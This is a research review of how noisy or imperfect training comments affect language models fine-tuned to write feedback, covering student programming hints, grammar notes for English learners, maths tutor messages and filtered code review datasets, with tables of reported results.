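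The corrected program in the prompt probably matters more than either of these. *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback* (2023), one of the studies behind this design, explains why it is there. GPT-4 could not run code, so the system tested the student's program and gave the model the first test that failed. It also asked GPT-4 for ten repaired programs, passed on the correct one closest to the student's own, and then asked for a hint. In the Auckland study, every model received the same corrected program, so the models only had to describe the difference between two short programs, not find the bug.

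A model can infer a correct hint from the difference between the two programs in the prompt, but it usually can't infer a wrong hint this way. A model that learns to describe the difference will therefore predict most of the training hints fairly well on all 30 programs. It can learn a similar rule for the wrong hints only if many students made the same mistake.

Repetition may have helped as well. The 1,903 hints average about 63 per program, of which perhaps 14 were wrong. When such errors differ from one another, a model that favours its most probable output can avoid reproducing them. The paper does not give the decoding settings or show how often students repeated each other's errors, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

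### The same thirty programs

Another possible explanation is that the fine-tuned models were tested on programs they had trained on. The paper describes no programs held back for testing. It reports fine-tuning on the 1,903 hints, which cover all 30 programs, and then testing on 30 programs that appear to be the same ones. If so, the models had already trained on dozens of hints for each test program, and "familiarity with the domain" may largely mean familiarity with those 30 programs. That would be good enough for a course where the same exercises and bugs recur each year, but the results would not show that the models can explain a new bug.

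*Hints-In-Browser* (Kotalwar, Gotovos and Singla, 2024), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, suggests that some of the benefit does carry over. The team fine-tuned the same two base models on hints written by GPT-4 and tested them on separate programs. They counted a hint as good only if it was correct, informative and easy to understand, and did not give too much away. Across 71 test programs, the share of good hints rose from 36% to 77% for Llama3 and from 27% to 51% for Phi3. They also tried nine faulty programs for three tasks absent from the training data. Llama3 went from two good hints to six, and Phi3 from none to three.

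The same study suggests how much closeness to the training data matters. For one set of Python exercises, Kotalwar and colleagues varied the amount of training data and measured how many tokens separated each test program from the most similar training program.

| Share of the training data used | Average distance to the nearest training program | Good hints from Llama3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 tokens | 60% |
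| 50% | 10 tokens | 68% |
| 100% | 6 tokens | 96% |

The figure was 52% without fine-tuning. More data also meant closer matches, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having more data from the effect of having closer matches. In the Auckland study, the distance was apparently zero.

A harder test gave much weaker results, even though the training comments were cleaner. In *Fine-Tuning Models for Automated Code Review Feedback*, Kumar, Lones and colleagues (2026) trained Code Llama, an older model with seven billion parameters, on 425 faulty Java programs with feedback. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the examples, and Kumar, who teaches introductory programming, checked that the feedback was correct. The researchers tested the model on kinds of bugs missing from its training data and gave it only the faulty program in the prompt.

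Fine-tuning raised the share of feedback that identified the main problem from 20% to 61%, but 47% of the feedback still contained misleading suggestions. The 61% may be too high, because the paper also gives accuracies of 49% and 52% for the two categories of bug it covers, and an average of those can't exceed 52%.

The base model, the programming language and the rating scheme all differ from the Auckland study, so the gap between 61% and 87% does not measure the effect of any one condition. But the results do show that correct training comments do not guarantee correct feedback. Giving the model the corrected program, or testing it on bugs it was trained on, could easily affect the feedback's correctness more than errors in a fifth of the training comments. To find out, researchers could train a model on the Auckland hints for 20 of the programs and test it on the other ten, with and without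 the corrected program in the prompt.

### Partial imitation

About 46% of the students' hints gave a fix. With the same prompt, Llama3 and Phi3 gave a fix every time before fine-tuning; afterwards, Llama3 did so in 71.7% of its hints and Phi3 in 98.3%. Llama3 therefore moved about halfway towards the students' rate, while Phi3 hardly moved.

Average hint length changed far more, falling from 256 words to 48 for Llama3, close to the students' 46, and from 211 to 68 for Phi3. Both models' hints almost never cited line numbers, although one in nine student hints did.

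Decoding could explain some of these differences, such as the near absence of line numbers, but the fixes look more like behavior left over from the models' earlier training. If fine-tuning changed the length of the hints and left much else in place, the models may also have retained their earlier knowledge of C, which would have kept them from repeating the students' mistakes.

A closer match might not have been better for learners. A hint that includes a fix is easier to act on but leaves the student less to work out. Pădurean and colleagues did not try the models in a classroom, so no students judged which hints they preferred or whether the hints sounded like a peer's.

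### Inherited misconceptions

Pădurean and colleagues report no sign that the models had inherited misconceptions from the students, but they warn future users to watch for this. The ratings could easily have failed to reveal inherited misconceptions, because the experts marked hints as right or wrong and the paper describes no comparison between a model's wrong hints and the students' wrong hints on the same program. The fine-tuned models produced only about four wrong hints each, so this comparison would have taken only a few hours.

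In *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model* (2024), Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk fine-tuned the Vicuna model on tutoring dialogues about biology. When they trained the seven-billion-parameter version to write the student's side, including the misconceptions, its score on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness fell from 50.4% to 36.1%. Training it on the tutor's side instead raised the score slightly, to 52.4%. The Auckland hints are more like the tutor's side, because the students were explaining someone else's bug with the correct program in view. Comments from learners who are still confused might do more harm.

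Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, using synthetic algebra instead of real hints. They generated linear equations with worked solutions that were either correct or contained a known student error, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket. They then took three small models that could solve at least 90% of the equations and trained them on examples of a single error. The models also began to fail on types of equation where that error could not occur.

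Adding one correct solution for every four wrong ones restored most of the lost accuracy on those other types. The models still made the error more than 90% of the time where it applied. The researchers wanted this because they were building simulated students.

Training on ten different errors at once instead raised accuracy on correct solutions from 93% to 98%, perhaps because the contrast between errors helped the models tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. This fits the Auckland result, but the comparison is loose because Liu and colleagues measured accuracy by asking for correct solutions, whereas the Auckland hints were not labelled as right or wrong.

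The training examples also had to include the faulty reasoning. When they gave only wrong final answers, the models reproduced the intended error less than 30% of the time. A mistaken hint usually includes some of the reasoning behind it, so it may pass on a misconception more effectively than a wrong answer alone would.

The danger with the Auckland hints is therefore a program that most students misread in the same way. Correct hints on the other 29 programs might keep a model from repeating the mistake on them, but would not necessarily correct it on that one. Each model's published accuracy is an average over all 30 programs, so it could hide such a case.

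## Grammar notes and maths hints written to a standard

The Auckland students wrote their hints without a common standard, but professionals wrote the comments in two other collections under shared rules. In one, paid annotators explained grammatical errors to learners of English. In the other, a maths tutoring program gave the same message to every student who made a given error on a given question. Models trained on these collections still failed often, especially where the right comment was missing from their training data, which suggests that faulty training comments are not the main obstacle to good automated feedback.

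### How the annotators wrote the notes

*A Report on FCG GenChal 2022* (Nagata, Hagiwara and colleagues, 2023) describes the first shared task on feedback comments for language learners. In a shared task, several teams compete to build systems for the same problem with the same data. Each system received a sentence from a learner's essay, with the position of an error, and had to write a note explaining the error. The essays came from college students in Asia and covered only two topics, part-time jobs for students and a smoking ban in restaurants. All the errors involved prepositions, in a broad sense that includes a missing "to" before a verb.

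*GenChal 2022*, the official description of the task by Nagata, Hagiwara and colleagues, gives the example "He agrees the opinion", with "agrees the" marked as the error. The note reads "The verb agree is an intransitive verb and cannot take direct objects", followed by an instruction to add the appropriate preposition. The annotators left out the word "with" on purpose. Each note had to explain the error, not just point it out or correct it, and they tried to lead writers to the solution without stating it, although some notes do state it.

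*Creating Corpora for Research in Feedback Comment Generation* (Nagata, Inui and Ishikawa, 2020) describes how the collections that the task builds on were made. Two professional annotators wrote the notes on prepositions. Each had more than ten years' experience of analysing English sentences, and one had also taught English writing for two years. Four trial sessions helped settle the guidelines. The annotators read each essay to the end before commenting, wrote a note on every preposition error, and then checked and revised their notes.

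For the shared task, experts wrote notes in English and Japanese. The Japanese notes were much better, so the organisers translated those into English. The work took about three years and produced 4,868 notes for training, 170 for development and 215 for testing.

The training data still had faults. One of the competing teams, Koyama, Takamura and Okazaki (2023), in *The Tokyo Tech and AIST System at the GenChal 2022 Shared Task*, corrected 1,770 training examples by hand, more than a third of the total. But the faults they list are formal ones, such as misplaced error positions, mismatched brackets and grammatical errors, which would rarely mislead a learner. They did not measure the effect of the corrections separately.

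The rules also encouraged generic advice. An annotator who avoids giving the answer has to send the learner elsewhere, and many notes end by telling the learner to look up a word in a dictionary. This advice is accurate, but it would fit almost any error with a verb. Behzad, Zeldes and Schneider (2022), in *Sentence-level Feedback Generation for English Language Learners*, call these endings boilerplate and report that their model wrote many of them too.

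### Two scores for each system

Human raters compared each generated note with the annotator's and counted it as right if it contained similar information and nothing irrelevant to the marked error. Systems could decline to comment. Precision was the share of a system's notes that were right, recall was the share of the 215 errors that received a right note, and F1 combined the two. For a system that always comments, all three are equal. The organisers' baseline, a small network not previously trained on other text, had an F1 of 31.16, or 67 right notes out of 215.

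The automatic score uses BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences. The baseline scored 33.40, which is close to the raters' figure only by coincidence, because the raters counted correct notes rather than shared wording. *Toward a Task of Feedback Comment Generation for Writing Learning* (Nagata, 2019) had already tested BLEU on pairs of human comments. Random pairs averaged 13. Pairs with the same content averaged 61 but ranged from 15 to 99, so a correct note in unusual words can score as low as a wrong one.

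Seven teams submitted results. Five used T5, a pre-trained language model from 2020.

| System | BLEU-based F1 | Human-rated F1 | Right notes out of 215 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, adapting a similar training note | 48.4 | 62.2 | 133 |
| T5, with altered sentences added to the data | 46.3 | 60.9 | 131 |
| T5, with part-of-speech labels | 47.4 | 60.9 | 130 |
| T5, with the task data only | 47.1 | 58.6 | 126 |
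| T5, with predicted grammar terms | 46.0 | 56.3 | 121 |
| GPT-2, with hand-corrected data | 43.4 | 56.2 | 118 |
| BART, with training notes grouped by similarity | 43.7 | 35.8 | 77 |
| Baseline | 33.4 | 31.2 | 67 |

Across all eight systems, BLEU and the human ratings correlate at 0.85. But GPT-2 wrote 41 more correct notes than BART, even though their BLEU scores are almost the same.

Even the best system gave a wrong note or no note on 38% of the errors. The raters counted a sound note as wrong if it addressed a different aspect of the error, which makes the systems look somewhat worse than they were.

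### Wrong notes from sound examples

The organisers marked notes right or wrong. Behzad and colleagues then read half of their system's notes marked wrong and sorted them by fault. The percentages are approximate.

- In 54%, both the explanation and the suggestion were wrong.
- In 22%, the explanation and the suggestion did not match, because one was right and the other was wrong or incomplete.
- In 14%, the suggestion was right but the note opened by telling the learner that the usage was not incorrect, although it was.
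- In 12%, the note was acceptable and the rater had made a mistake, in the team's own judgement.

Another team's system also had the third fault. It generated a comment on "a very important of people" that called the preposition "not grammatically incorrect". Some of the annotators' notes concern usages that are possible but unnatural, such as "at the public place", so the phrase was probably true where the annotators used it. The models reproduced it without learning when it applies, much as Insta-Reviewer generated criticisms of some reports for faults that only other reports had.

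A second count by Behzad and colleagues shows how much the system depended on notes it had already seen. In 41 test cases, it reproduced the annotator's note exactly, and all 41 notes also appeared word for word in the training data. Another 51 test notes appeared there too, and for 38 of them the system wrote a correct note in different words. So it was right on 79 of the 92 errors (86%) for which the annotator's note was already in the training data. If these counts refer to the team's best model, which wrote 133 correct notes, it was right on only 54 of the other 123 errors (44%). Errors with a repeated note are probably more common and easier, so having seen the note in training may not explain the whole gap.

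An earlier experiment shows how a model trained on correct comments can generate a false one. Hanawa, Nagata and Inui (2021), in *Exploring Methods for Generating Feedback Comments for Writing Learning*, trained a network of the same type as the later baseline on Japanese notes about the same two essay topics. For the sentence "I disagree to you", the network produced a note with the false claim that "disagree" is a transitive verb and needs no preposition. Annotators write such notes about "discuss" and "reach", where they are correct. Plausible but false rules like this made up 8.3% of the network's notes on one topic and 6.6% on the other. A simpler method, which copied the whole note from the most similar training example, produced them 0.9% of the time.

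Hanawa and colleagues also trained both methods on general comments, which cover articles, word choice, organisation and punctuation as well as prepositions.

| | Preposition notes | General comments |
|---|---|---|
| Training comments per topic | about 2,400 | about 11,700 |
| Right when the network wrote the comment | 41% and 46% | 19% and 20% |
| Right when the method copied a whole comment | 32% and 37% | 28% and 30% |
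| Network's comments that mixed several training comments | about 5% | about 49% |

The network's accuracy fell by more than half when it had nearly five times as much data. Hanawa and colleagues suggest that when there are many types of comment, a new sentence often resembles examples of several types, and the network then writes a comment that blends them. One such comment began by discussing subject-verb agreement and ended by discussing a superfluous "be".

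General comments also leave annotators more choice about what to mention. When two annotators commented on the same 20 essays, they wrote 175 and 182 comments, of which only 78 matched in content. Even if every comment is correct, this variation limits how well a model can imitate the comments, because it cannot predict which of several real problems the annotator will choose.

### Enlarging the data

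Since familiar notes were so much easier, more training examples should have helped. Behzad and colleagues tried adding synthetic comments, which are written by a language model and which other researchers have used for essay feedback. They collected new learner sentences with preposition errors, had their fine-tuned T5 write notes on them, and trained T5 again. They mixed the new examples with the 4,868 originals in one version, and trained on the new examples first and then the originals in another.

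| Synthetic notes added | BLEU, mixed | BLEU, in two stages | Human-rated F1, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.11 | – | 58.60 |
| 544, on essays from the same collection | 47.25 | 46.76 | 61.90 |
| 5,000, on other texts | 46.91 | 45.95 | 61.40 |
| 6,973, on other texts | 45.36 | 44.97 | not rated |

With the 544 synthetic notes, human raters judged seven more of the 215 notes correct, a difference that could easily be chance. BLEU rose by only 0.14, and it fell in the other five versions.

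More surprisingly, the human rating did not fall even though 5,000 synthetic notes made up half of the training data. The model that wrote them was right on about 59% of the test errors, so perhaps 2,000 of the notes were wrong, and more if it did worse on unfamiliar topics. A likely reason is that the mistakes in the notes were the model's own. Training on them reinforces what the model would have written anyway, so it adds few new faults and little new knowledge.

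Mistakes from a different source could do more harm. The experiment also cannot show whether BLEU fell with the largest set because of errors in the notes or because of the change of topics. Behzad and colleagues suspect noise, but they don't report checking the quality of the synthetic notes. Rating a hundred of them would have helped to identify the cause.

In *Error syntax aware augmentation of feedback comment generation dataset*, Babakov, Lysyuk and colleagues (2022) avoided comments of unknown quality by keeping the annotators' notes and changing the learners' sentences. One learner's sentence began "They can help their father or mother about money" and went on to mention university costs. A grammar parser found that "about" depends on "help" and "money", so the team cut the sentence after "money" and had a language model write eight to ten new endings, leaving the error and its explanation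 unchanged. This method produced about 43,000 examples.

BLEU on the development data rose from 64 to 67. Part of that gain may come from longer training, because the team started with the model already trained on the original data. On the test data, their system wrote 131 correct notes, against 126 for Behzad and colleagues' T5 of the same size without added data. The two teams also trained their models differently, so the comparison is rough, and a gain of five notes would be small for nine times as many examples. The new endings vary the part of the sentence that does not matter to the note, so they cannot teach the model about a verb or preposition that the annotators never discussed.

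Two teams got some benefit from a much simpler step, checking the words quoted in each generated note. Koyama and colleagues discarded any note that quoted a word missing from the learner's sentence, which raised their score on the development data by about half a point. Ueda and Komachi (2023), in *TMU Feedback Comment Generation System Using Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Language Models*, first looked for a synonym in the sentence. When their model wrote about "limit" and the learner had written "restricted", the program replaced the quoted word with "restrict" and kept the note. Neither check detects a note that quotes the right word but states a false rule about it.

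### Hints from a maths tutor

The grammar notes varied in wording even when two annotators explained the same rule. The maths hints that McNichols, Lee and colleagues (2024) used in *Can Large Language Models Replicate ITS Feedback on Open-Ended Math Questions?* did not vary in this way because they came from an intelligent tutoring system (ITS), a program that recognises errors its designers expected and responds with a message they prepared.

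In one question, a golfer starts with 13 balls and loses one at each hole, and the student must write an expression for the number left after x holes. The answer is 13 − x. If a student writes 13x − 1, the tutor replies that the numbers are right and asks the student to think about what stays constant and what changes. The data cover 100 such questions and 11 types of error, which gives 1,100 messages for 26,845 different wrong answers.

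McNichols and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, and GPT-3.5 on 100 examples each, partly because Mistral soon overfitted when trained on all 1,100 messages. They tested the models on 500 other answers and repeated each experiment five times with different selections. All the test answers were new, but some also belonged to questions absent from training, and others contained types of error absent from training. The prompt included no example, one fixed example, or an example of the same error. The table gives the BLEU scores of the fine-tuned models on a scale from 0 to 100.

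| Model and prompt | New answers | New questions | New error types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no example | 16.4 | 12.8 | 6.1 |
| Mistral, fixed example | 24.0 | 11.1 | 11.4 |
| Mistral, same-error example | 34.2 | 33.7 | – |
| GPT-3.5, no example | 28.5 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5, fixed example | 21.5 | – | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5, same-error example | 50.9 | 50.2 | – |

When the prompt included an example of the same error, both models did about as well on new questions as on new answers. They mostly had to copy the example and change details such as the objects in the question. On new error types, GPT-3.5 scored only 12.1. McNichols and colleagues conclude that the models learned the format of the feedback without understanding the students' errors.

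The fall from about 50 to 12 exaggerates the effect of unfamiliar errors, because the prompt changed as well. With the fixed example in both prompts, GPT-3.5's score fell from 21.5 on new questions to 12.1 on new error types. Mistral's score did not fall with the fixed example, but without any example it halved between the two. Fine-tuning still helped with new error types, raising Mistral from 5.5 to 11.4 and GPT-3.5 from 4.1 to 12.1 with the fixed example, probably because the models had picked up the tutor's style.

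BLEU is also a poor test of understanding here, because the tutor has one prepared sentence for each error and an experienced teacher who had never seen that sentence would score badly too. For the answer 13x − 1, the model without training on that error generated a question about whether the number of balls goes up or down as the golfer plays more holes. This question points to a real fault in the answer, since 13x − 1 grows with every hole while the number of balls shrinks, although McNichols and colleagues call the question misleading. The paper's own illustration of a prompt pairs the same answer with almost the same question.

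The study shows that perfectly consistent training messages do not enable a model to reproduce a message it has never seen. It does not show whether the models' own hints for new errors were any good, because it had no human ratings or labels for whether a hint was valid, which other work on maths feedback has used. The grammar task provides better evidence on that point, since human raters judged the content of its notes.

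### Grammar notes without fine-tuning

Newer models can write accurate grammar notes from a prompt alone. *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more detailed standard than the one from 2022. Annotators choose one of 81 error types and judge whether the error breaks a general rule or concerns a single expression. They then write an explanation and a suggestion, and record whether the suggestion gives the answer or only a hint. Two annotators applied the standard to 456 examples and agreed on the error type 63% of the time in the first batch and 76% in the last, after discussing their disagreements.

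Coyne and colleagues then prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to comment on 197 of the errors. The prompt included the correction and usually a few of the annotators' comments as examples. Four English teachers who did not know the source of each comment rated about 97% of both the human and the generated comments as factually correct. On overall quality, the human comments averaged 4.45 out of 5 and the generated ones between 4.48 and 4.50, depending on the prompt.

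Annotators gave a hint instead of the answer in 41% of cases, but GPT-4o did so in at most 3%, even though its prompt encouraged hints and included examples. T5, which was fine-tuned on thousands of notes that withhold the answer, did learn to give hints and to recommend consulting a dictionary.

When GPT-4o had to fill in one of 149 templates based on the annotators' comments, it gave hints in 40% of cases, about as often as people did. But the templates fitted only 77% of the test errors. For the rest, the model was supposed to write nothing, but it usually filled in an unsuitable template. Those comments averaged 2.88, compared with 4.40 when it chose the right template. The researchers, like the maths tutor's designers, could prepare good messages only for errors they had anticipated.

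Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, moved from studying selected errors to studying essays from a university course. GPT-4o corrected 20,255 drafts by 1,899 learners, and three systems turned the corrections into 144,790 comments. In two systems, GPT-4o wrote the comments, and the third filled in templates without a language model. Four teachers with at least nine years' experience rated 581 comments. About half of these formed a sample balanced across systems and proficiency levels, which gave the following results.

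| | Templates | GPT-4o, simple prompt | GPT-4o, one comment per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factually correct | 92% | 96% | 92% |
| Explains what is wrong and why | 28% | 99% | 98% |
| Gives the correction directly | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Overall quality, out of 5 | 3.14 | 4.51 | 4.36 |

These figures are not directly comparable with the 62% from 2022, because a note then also had to match the annotator's content. But they suggest that accuracy is no longer the main reason to fine-tune a model on grammar notes. A school may still want to do so to get hints instead of answers.

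The students' reactions would not have revealed the weakness of the templates. Only about half of the students opened the feedback. Those who rated comments liked 90% of the template comments, compared with 95% and 93% for the other two systems, even though most template comments did not explain the error. Teachers gave the comments that students liked an average rating of 4.12 and those they disliked 3.83, but the difference was not statistically significant. Selecting training comments by such likes would probably keep many that correct an error without explaining it.

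## Filtering vague comments out of code review data

Students' likes would be a poor filter for training comments, but a language model can do the sorting. In *Too Noisy To Learn*, Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) used language models to find the vague comments in a large collection of code reviews, deleted those comments and retrained two models on the rest. The retrained models wrote more specific comments, although nobody checked whether the comments were true.

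In code review, a programmer proposes a change to a program, and other programmers read it and comment before the project accepts it. Their comments may point out a bug, suggest a clearer name or just ask what a line is for.

### The CodeReviewer dataset

Li, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training*, collected reviews from more than 1,000 open-source projects on GitHub. Their dataset, CodeReviewer, covers nine programming languages. It has 117,739 training pairs and about 10,000 test pairs, each consisting of a code change and one reviewer's comment on it. A model receives the change as a short excerpt from one file, with the added and removed lines marked. The model the researchers built for this data, also called CodeReviewer, has 223 million parameters, which is small by present standards.

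Li, Lu and colleagues had already cleaned the comments with hand-written rules and a classifier trained on labelled examples, but many vague ones remained. In one example, a programmer adds the line `this.useWriterSchema = true;` and the reviewer asks, "Why do we have this flag?" Liu and colleagues labelled this comment noisy because it does not ask for a change. In another, a programmer puts a single item into an array only to turn the array into a list. The reviewer writes that this "can be simplified" and supplies the shorter code, and they labelled that comment valid.

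The question about the flag may have been a good one, because the programmer could answer it and the answer might reveal a mistake. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *DeepCRCEval* that asking questions does not work for the models in these studies, which write one comment and never see the reply.

"Why do we need this?" also fits almost any change, so it is likely to be a concentrated fault, and trained models do write it. In an example from Li, Lu and colleagues, a programmer lowers the priority of a log message so that it no longer appears by default, and the reviewer objects that users need to see it. CodeT5, a general code model that the researchers fine-tuned on the same data, wrote, "Why do we need this change?" The researchers generated the comments with a beam search that kept ten partial texts, which favours stock phrases like this.

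### How many comments are unsuitable

Three groups have checked samples of the dataset by hand, with different definitions of a bad comment.

Tufano, Dabić and colleagues (2024), in *Code Review Automation*, examined test data from three systems, including CodeReviewer. Some examples tested writing review comments, and others tested revising code in response to a comment. The researchers discarded an example if a person could not tell from the code what the comment meant, or if the comment requested no change or belonged to different code. They discarded 574 of 2,291 examples (25%) overall, including 132 of the 412 CodeReviewer examples for writing comments (32%).

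Liu and colleagues called a comment noisy if it was unclear or did not ask for a direct and applicable change. By that standard, 98 of 270 training comments (36%) were noisy. They later applied the same guidelines to a sample of the test comments and found 148 of 371 (40%) noisy.

In *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model given only the code excerpt could be expected to write the comment. They found 184 of 383 training pairs (48%) unsuitable.

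| Audit | CodeReviewer comments checked | Unsuitable | Question asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tufano and colleagues | 412 (test, Java only) | 32% | Can a person tell what the comment asks for? |
| Liu and colleagues | 270 (training) | 36% | Does the comment clearly ask for a change? |
| Centellas-Claros and colleagues | 383 (training) | 48% | Could a model write it from the excerpt? |

The gap between 36% and 48% is too large to be chance, but most of it comes from how the groups defined unsuitable comments. Centellas-Claros and colleagues rejected 61 comments because they depended on information outside the excerpt. The other 123 unsuitable comments were 32% of the 383 in the sample. So the three groups roughly agree that about a third of the comments are unclear or ask for nothing. The agreement is looser than these percentages make it look, because Tufano and colleagues also discarded some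 comments for missing context, such as "ah, ok, that would be clearer", which makes sense only after the earlier messages. Their sample was also not random, because it included the 100 comments that the model had matched most closely.

Lu and colleagues applied a stricter standard, accepting only comments that were of good quality, dealt with a defect or an improvement, were not questions and needed no context from outside the excerpt. Only 8 of 100 comments from CodeReviewer passed. Forty-six were questions, and 54 needed outside context. That 54% is far above the 16% that Centellas-Claros and colleagues attributed to missing context, probably in part because they classified each comment by its main problem, so a question that also lacked context counted as a question.

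Newer datasets also contain low-quality comments after filtering. For *LAURA* (2025), a system that looks up similar past reviews before writing one, the researchers removed bot comments and favoured comments after which programmers changed code within ten lines of the comment. In a manual check of 240 comments, 65 (27%) were still low quality. A nearby change is imperfect evidence that a comment was useful, since Tufano and colleagues found 74 cases where the programmer changed the code but did not do what the reviewer had asked.

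### Sorting comments with a language model

Liu and colleagues tested three language models, GPT-3.5 and the open models CodeLlama and Llama 3, as filters on their 270 labelled comments. They tried each model with short and long instructions, and with and without the code. To clean the data, they chose GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 with the short instructions and no code. The next table scales their results to 1,000 comments, of which 637 are valid.

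| Filter | Valid comments kept | Noisy comments kept | Valid comments lost | Valid share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 637 | 363 | 0 | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | 233 | 41 | 404 | 85% |
| Llama 3 | 541 | 178 | 96 | 75% |

GPT-3.5 removes nearly nine in ten noisy comments but also throws away almost two thirds of the valid ones. Llama 3 loses few valid comments but leaves about half of the noise. Which filter is better depends on whether the model being trained suffers more from bad examples or from having fewer good ones, and only retraining can settle that. (Researchers can also avoid the loss by rewriting poor comments instead of deleting them, as Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2026), in *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, did.)

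The 85% figure is based on only the 74 of 270 comments that GPT-3.5 kept, so the true share could be anywhere from about 75% to 91%. GPT-3.5 also kept more of the full dataset (34%) than of the sample (27%). When Centellas-Claros and colleagues later repeated the test on the same 270 comments, it kept 33%, and 85% of those were valid.

Cleaning the whole dataset with GPT-3.5 cost $50 and took 39 hours.

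Surprisingly, the filters worked best without the code. When Liu and colleagues added the code change to the short instructions, the share of valid comments among those kept fell from 85% to 76% for GPT-3.5 and from 75% to 67% for Llama 3. They suggest that the longer prompt distracted the models. The filters they used saw only the comment, so they could judge only how it sounded. Tufano and colleagues found a clear-sounding comment, "there's no need for final in interfaces", paired with code that was not an interface. A filter cannot catch that error without seeing the code.

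The filters sometimes made errors because a comment sounded technical. They often accepted questions that contained technical terms but requested no change, such as one asking why a particular setting was missing from the previous version of the code.

### Training on what was left

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned CodeReviewer and CodeT5 on the full dataset and on each of the two filtered versions. To see the effect of size alone, they also drew two random subsets of the full dataset, each the same size as one of the filtered versions. These subsets should contain the same proportion of noisy comments as the full dataset.

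The table shows BLEU-4 scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers did not clean the test data, but they also scored the outputs on 452 test comments that people had labelled valid.

| Training data | Pairs | CodeReviewer, all test comments | CodeReviewer, valid test comments | CodeT5, all test comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 117,739 | 5.73 | 6.17 | 5.19 |
| Kept by GPT-3.5 | 39,625 | 6.04 | 6.97 | 5.67 |
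| Random, same size | 39,625 | 5.63 | 6.20 | 5.20 |
| Kept by Llama 3 | 87,872 | 5.97 | 6.63 | 5.54 |
| Random, same size | 87,872 | 5.63 | 6.18 | 5.21 |

Discarding two thirds of the data at random lowered CodeReviewer's score by only 0.10 and did not lower CodeT5's at all. Because losing data did so little harm, cleaner data mattered more than a larger dataset, and both models did slightly better with the strict GPT-3.5 filter than with the lenient Llama 3 filter. This may not hold for smaller collections. There were only 434 instructor reviews of project reports, for example, and deleting two thirds of them would leave fewer than 150.

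The test comments here still included the noise, so cleaning the test data cannot explain the gain either. It may explain part of the gain that Shi and colleagues reported.

When fine-tuned on data filtered by GPT-3.5, CodeT5 came within 0.06 points of CodeReviewer fine-tuned on the full, unfiltered data. CodeReviewer is a version of CodeT5 that was trained further on a collection with about 2.5 million review comments. By this measure, removing bad examples from the fine-tuning data helped CodeT5 nearly as much as that extra training.

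But the gains are small in absolute terms. Li, Lu and colleagues had reported a score of 5.32 for CodeReviewer, and Liu and colleagues raised it to about 5.7 by halving the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each adjustment to its weights. This raised the score more than either filter did. All five versions in the table used the smaller batch size, so comparing them is still fair. The paper gives only one score per version, however, so readers cannot tell how much the scores would vary across repeated training runs.

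### What a BLEU score of 6 can show

A score near 6 means that the generated comments share few word sequences with the reviewers' comments, not that 94% of them are bad. A change can have several problems, but the dataset holds one comment on one of them. A model gets almost no credit for pointing out a different real problem or for making the reviewer's point in other words. None of CodeReviewer's 1,611 comments on Java code was identical to the reviewer's, but when Tufano and colleagues read the 100 with the highest overlap, they judged 50 correct. In one case, the reviewer had written "Use IOUtils instead", and the model wrote "Can we use Guava's IOUtils here?"

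A high BLEU score doesn't guarantee that a comment makes sense either. For the change that hid a log message, CodeReviewer wrote that the message was "an important debugging help" and should stay visible. The reviewer had made the same point, and CodeReviewer's comment scored 7.97. Codex, an early OpenAI code model given only a few examples in its prompt, wrote "I think this is a good example of how to use the docker", which scored 8.83. Li, Lu and colleagues themselves call BLEU unsuitable for this task.

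*CRScore* (Naik, Alenius and colleagues, 2024) found BLEU unsuitable for evaluating generated review comments. Two raters scored the relevance of comments that nine systems had generated for 300 code changes from the CodeReviewer test data, and the correlation between their ratings and BLEU was 0.000. The reviewers' own comments, which BLEU uses as the reference, averaged only 2.13 out of 5 for relevance, while GPT-3.5's averaged 2.90.

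Average scores over a whole test set may still be informative when the models are similar. In the original study by Li, Lu and colleagues, CodeReviewer scored just half a BLEU point higher than CodeT5, and six programmers also rated its comments more informative, by 3.60 to 3.03 out of 5. But Lu and colleagues found that some newer systems wrote worse comments than an older one, despite having reported higher overlap scores. The retraining scores can show at most that filtering moved the models' wording slightly closer to the reviewers', especially on valid comments, and that training on less data did no visible harm. Judging whether the comments became more useful requires human raters.

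### More informative comments, of unknown accuracy

Liu and colleagues rated comments from three versions of CodeReviewer on 100 test changes, without knowing which version wrote each one. They scored information from 1 to 5, based on how much a comment helps the programmer revise the code, and relevance from 1 to 3, based on how explicitly it points to the code that needs attention.

| Training data | Information (1–5) | Relevance (1–3) |
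|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3.44 | 2.48 |
| Kept by GPT-3.5 | 4.27 | 2.77 |
| Kept by Llama 3 | 4.08 | 2.72 |

Removing most of the vague training comments reduced the number of generated comments with an information score of 1 or 2 by between 73% and 80%. This is a much larger change than the BLEU scores suggest, and it is good evidence that the models had learned to be vague from their training data. The researchers did not rate comments from the models trained on random subsets, but those subsets were as noisy as the full data, so there is little reason to expect that they would have produced the same improvement.

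The evidence for the Llama 3 filter is weaker. Liu and colleagues also estimated the quality of all 10,169 test outputs by sorting each model's comments into 50 groups by topic and rating three typical comments from each group. By this rough method, the information score rose from 3.69 to 4.38 with the GPT-3.5 filter but only to 3.85 with the Llama 3 filter, and the relevance score rose only from 2.36 to 2.38 with Llama 3.

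The ratings did not cover whether a comment was logically correct. Liu and colleagues explain that judging this often takes knowledge of the whole project, and they warn that the models may have made up names that do not exist in the code. The filter selected comments that explicitly ask for a change, and such comments also get higher information scores, so a model could score well by making explicit requests that are wrong.

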